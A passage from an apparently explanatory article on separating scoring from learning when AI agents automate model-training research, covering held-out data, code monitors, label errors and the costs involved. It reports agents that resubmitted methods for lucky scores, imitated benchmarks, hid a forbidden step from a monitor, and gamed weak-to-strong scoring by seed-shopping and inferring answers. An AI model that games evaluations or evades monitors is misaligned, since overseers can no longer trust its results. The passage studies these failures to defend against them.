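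Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to help choose the methods for the final test, so they treat it as validation data and reserve the word "test" for Petri. They also report that, before any such choice, the method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The separation is stronger for the hidden benchmark than for the search benchmarks, because the operating system keeps the hidden data away from the agents. The agents know the names of the search benchmarks and can use the web, so the separation there depends on a rule against training on the questions. A monitor reads each method's code before it runs, and the evaluator refuses any method the monitor hasn't approved. The monitor and the agents are both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may miss the same things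 the agents do.

The researchers found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate a benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The figure covers only the cheating the researchers detected.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows why the extra measures are useful. They had agents train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They removed all the correct labels from the agents' environment and used a remote service to return the scores. But these scores apparently came from the same test sets as the reported results, and agents could submit as often as they liked.

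The agents found ways to avoid doing the task as intended without ever seeing a label. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In programming, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually right. They also tried one random seed after another and kept the one that happened to score best. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

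The best method recovered 97% of the gap between the weak and strong models on the main dataset. Wen and colleagues then tried two methods on other datasets, and one of the methods failed on programming. When they tested a method in Anthropic's training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted it well enough. Even so, the search score was a weak predictor of how the method would do there.

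### What separation can't fix

Dividing the data doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose the teachers' problems include "How many crates do you need for 400 bottles, at 24 per crate?" The answer is 17, but a teacher who always rounds down has written 16. The same kind of mistake appears in all four parts of the data. A model that learns to round down will do well in training and in the final test, but it will give customers wrong answers to problems like this one.

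Hiding scoring rules from a learner also does not correct errors in the rules. Wan and colleagues report that a Codex judge and one benchmark's official rules disagreed about 71 attempts by computer-using agents. A person who reviewed these attempts without knowing which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48, or about two thirds.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated AI safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Keeping scoring separate from learning can establish that a score was obtained fairly, but researchers still need other evidence that a high score means the system is safe.

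A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the team with 1,000 problems runs ten equally good models on its final test, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. The Ladder and similar methods slow this down. A measure can also be too easy to be useful. In one case study in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research group Arcadia Impact, the score reached its ceiling immediately and could no longer guide the search.

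A second scorer gives less protection if it has the same origins as the first. Codex wrote the descriptions that shaped one of SeekJudge's prompts. It also checked the labels of CUAStepBench, the researchers' own benchmark, and flagged 51 of them for review. Two people then corrected 12 and discarded seven disputed cases. They made the final decisions, but they had no special reason to recheck a wrong label that Codex had accepted. SeekJudge could then make the same mistake as Codex and be scored as correct. An independent expert who judged every case agreed with 80.9% of the final labels, which leaves plenty of room for such errors. AgentRewardBench is the better check on SeekJudge because its cases and labels came from other researchers.

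### Labels, computing time and slower debugging

The clearest drawback is that fewer labels are left for training. The team in the example trains on only half of its problems. Before the final test, it can recover some of the loss by retraining the chosen recipe on all 750 training, search and selection problems. AIRA_2 held back 20% of its training labels and never retrained on them, but it still did much better than the version whose agents scored themselves. Reliable scores therefore helped more than the extra labels in that case, though they might not with only 100 labelled examples. Somebody also has to prepare the splits, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues did by hand for each task.

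Scoring outside the learner's environment also takes computing time. AIRA_2 reruns each submitted program in a container with its own GPU. In VibeTraining-Bench, waiting for training and grading took between 35% and 95% of the recorded time, though Peng and colleagues don't give the share for grading alone. In SeekJudge, when the judge waited for each attempt to finish, each round of interaction between the agent and the computer took 58.5 seconds on average, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly from waiting for the verdict. Running part of the judging while the agent was still working reduced the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

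Debugging becomes slower when only a score is available, because a score doesn't show why an attempt failed. One agent in VibeTraining-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol, meant to continue training an existing model but gave the wrong file path, so training started from random parameters. It made this mistake in three versions before finding the cause. Correcting the path raised the validation result from 0 to 12 of 50 tasks. The agent had full records of the failed attempts. If it had seen only the zero score, it might have abandoned a sound recipe.

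A team can avoid much of this difficulty by debugging on the training problems, where it may read every label and error message. If a fault appears only on the search problems, the team can inspect a few of them, move those to the training set and continue with a slightly smaller search set. Even then, it should not inspect the final test.
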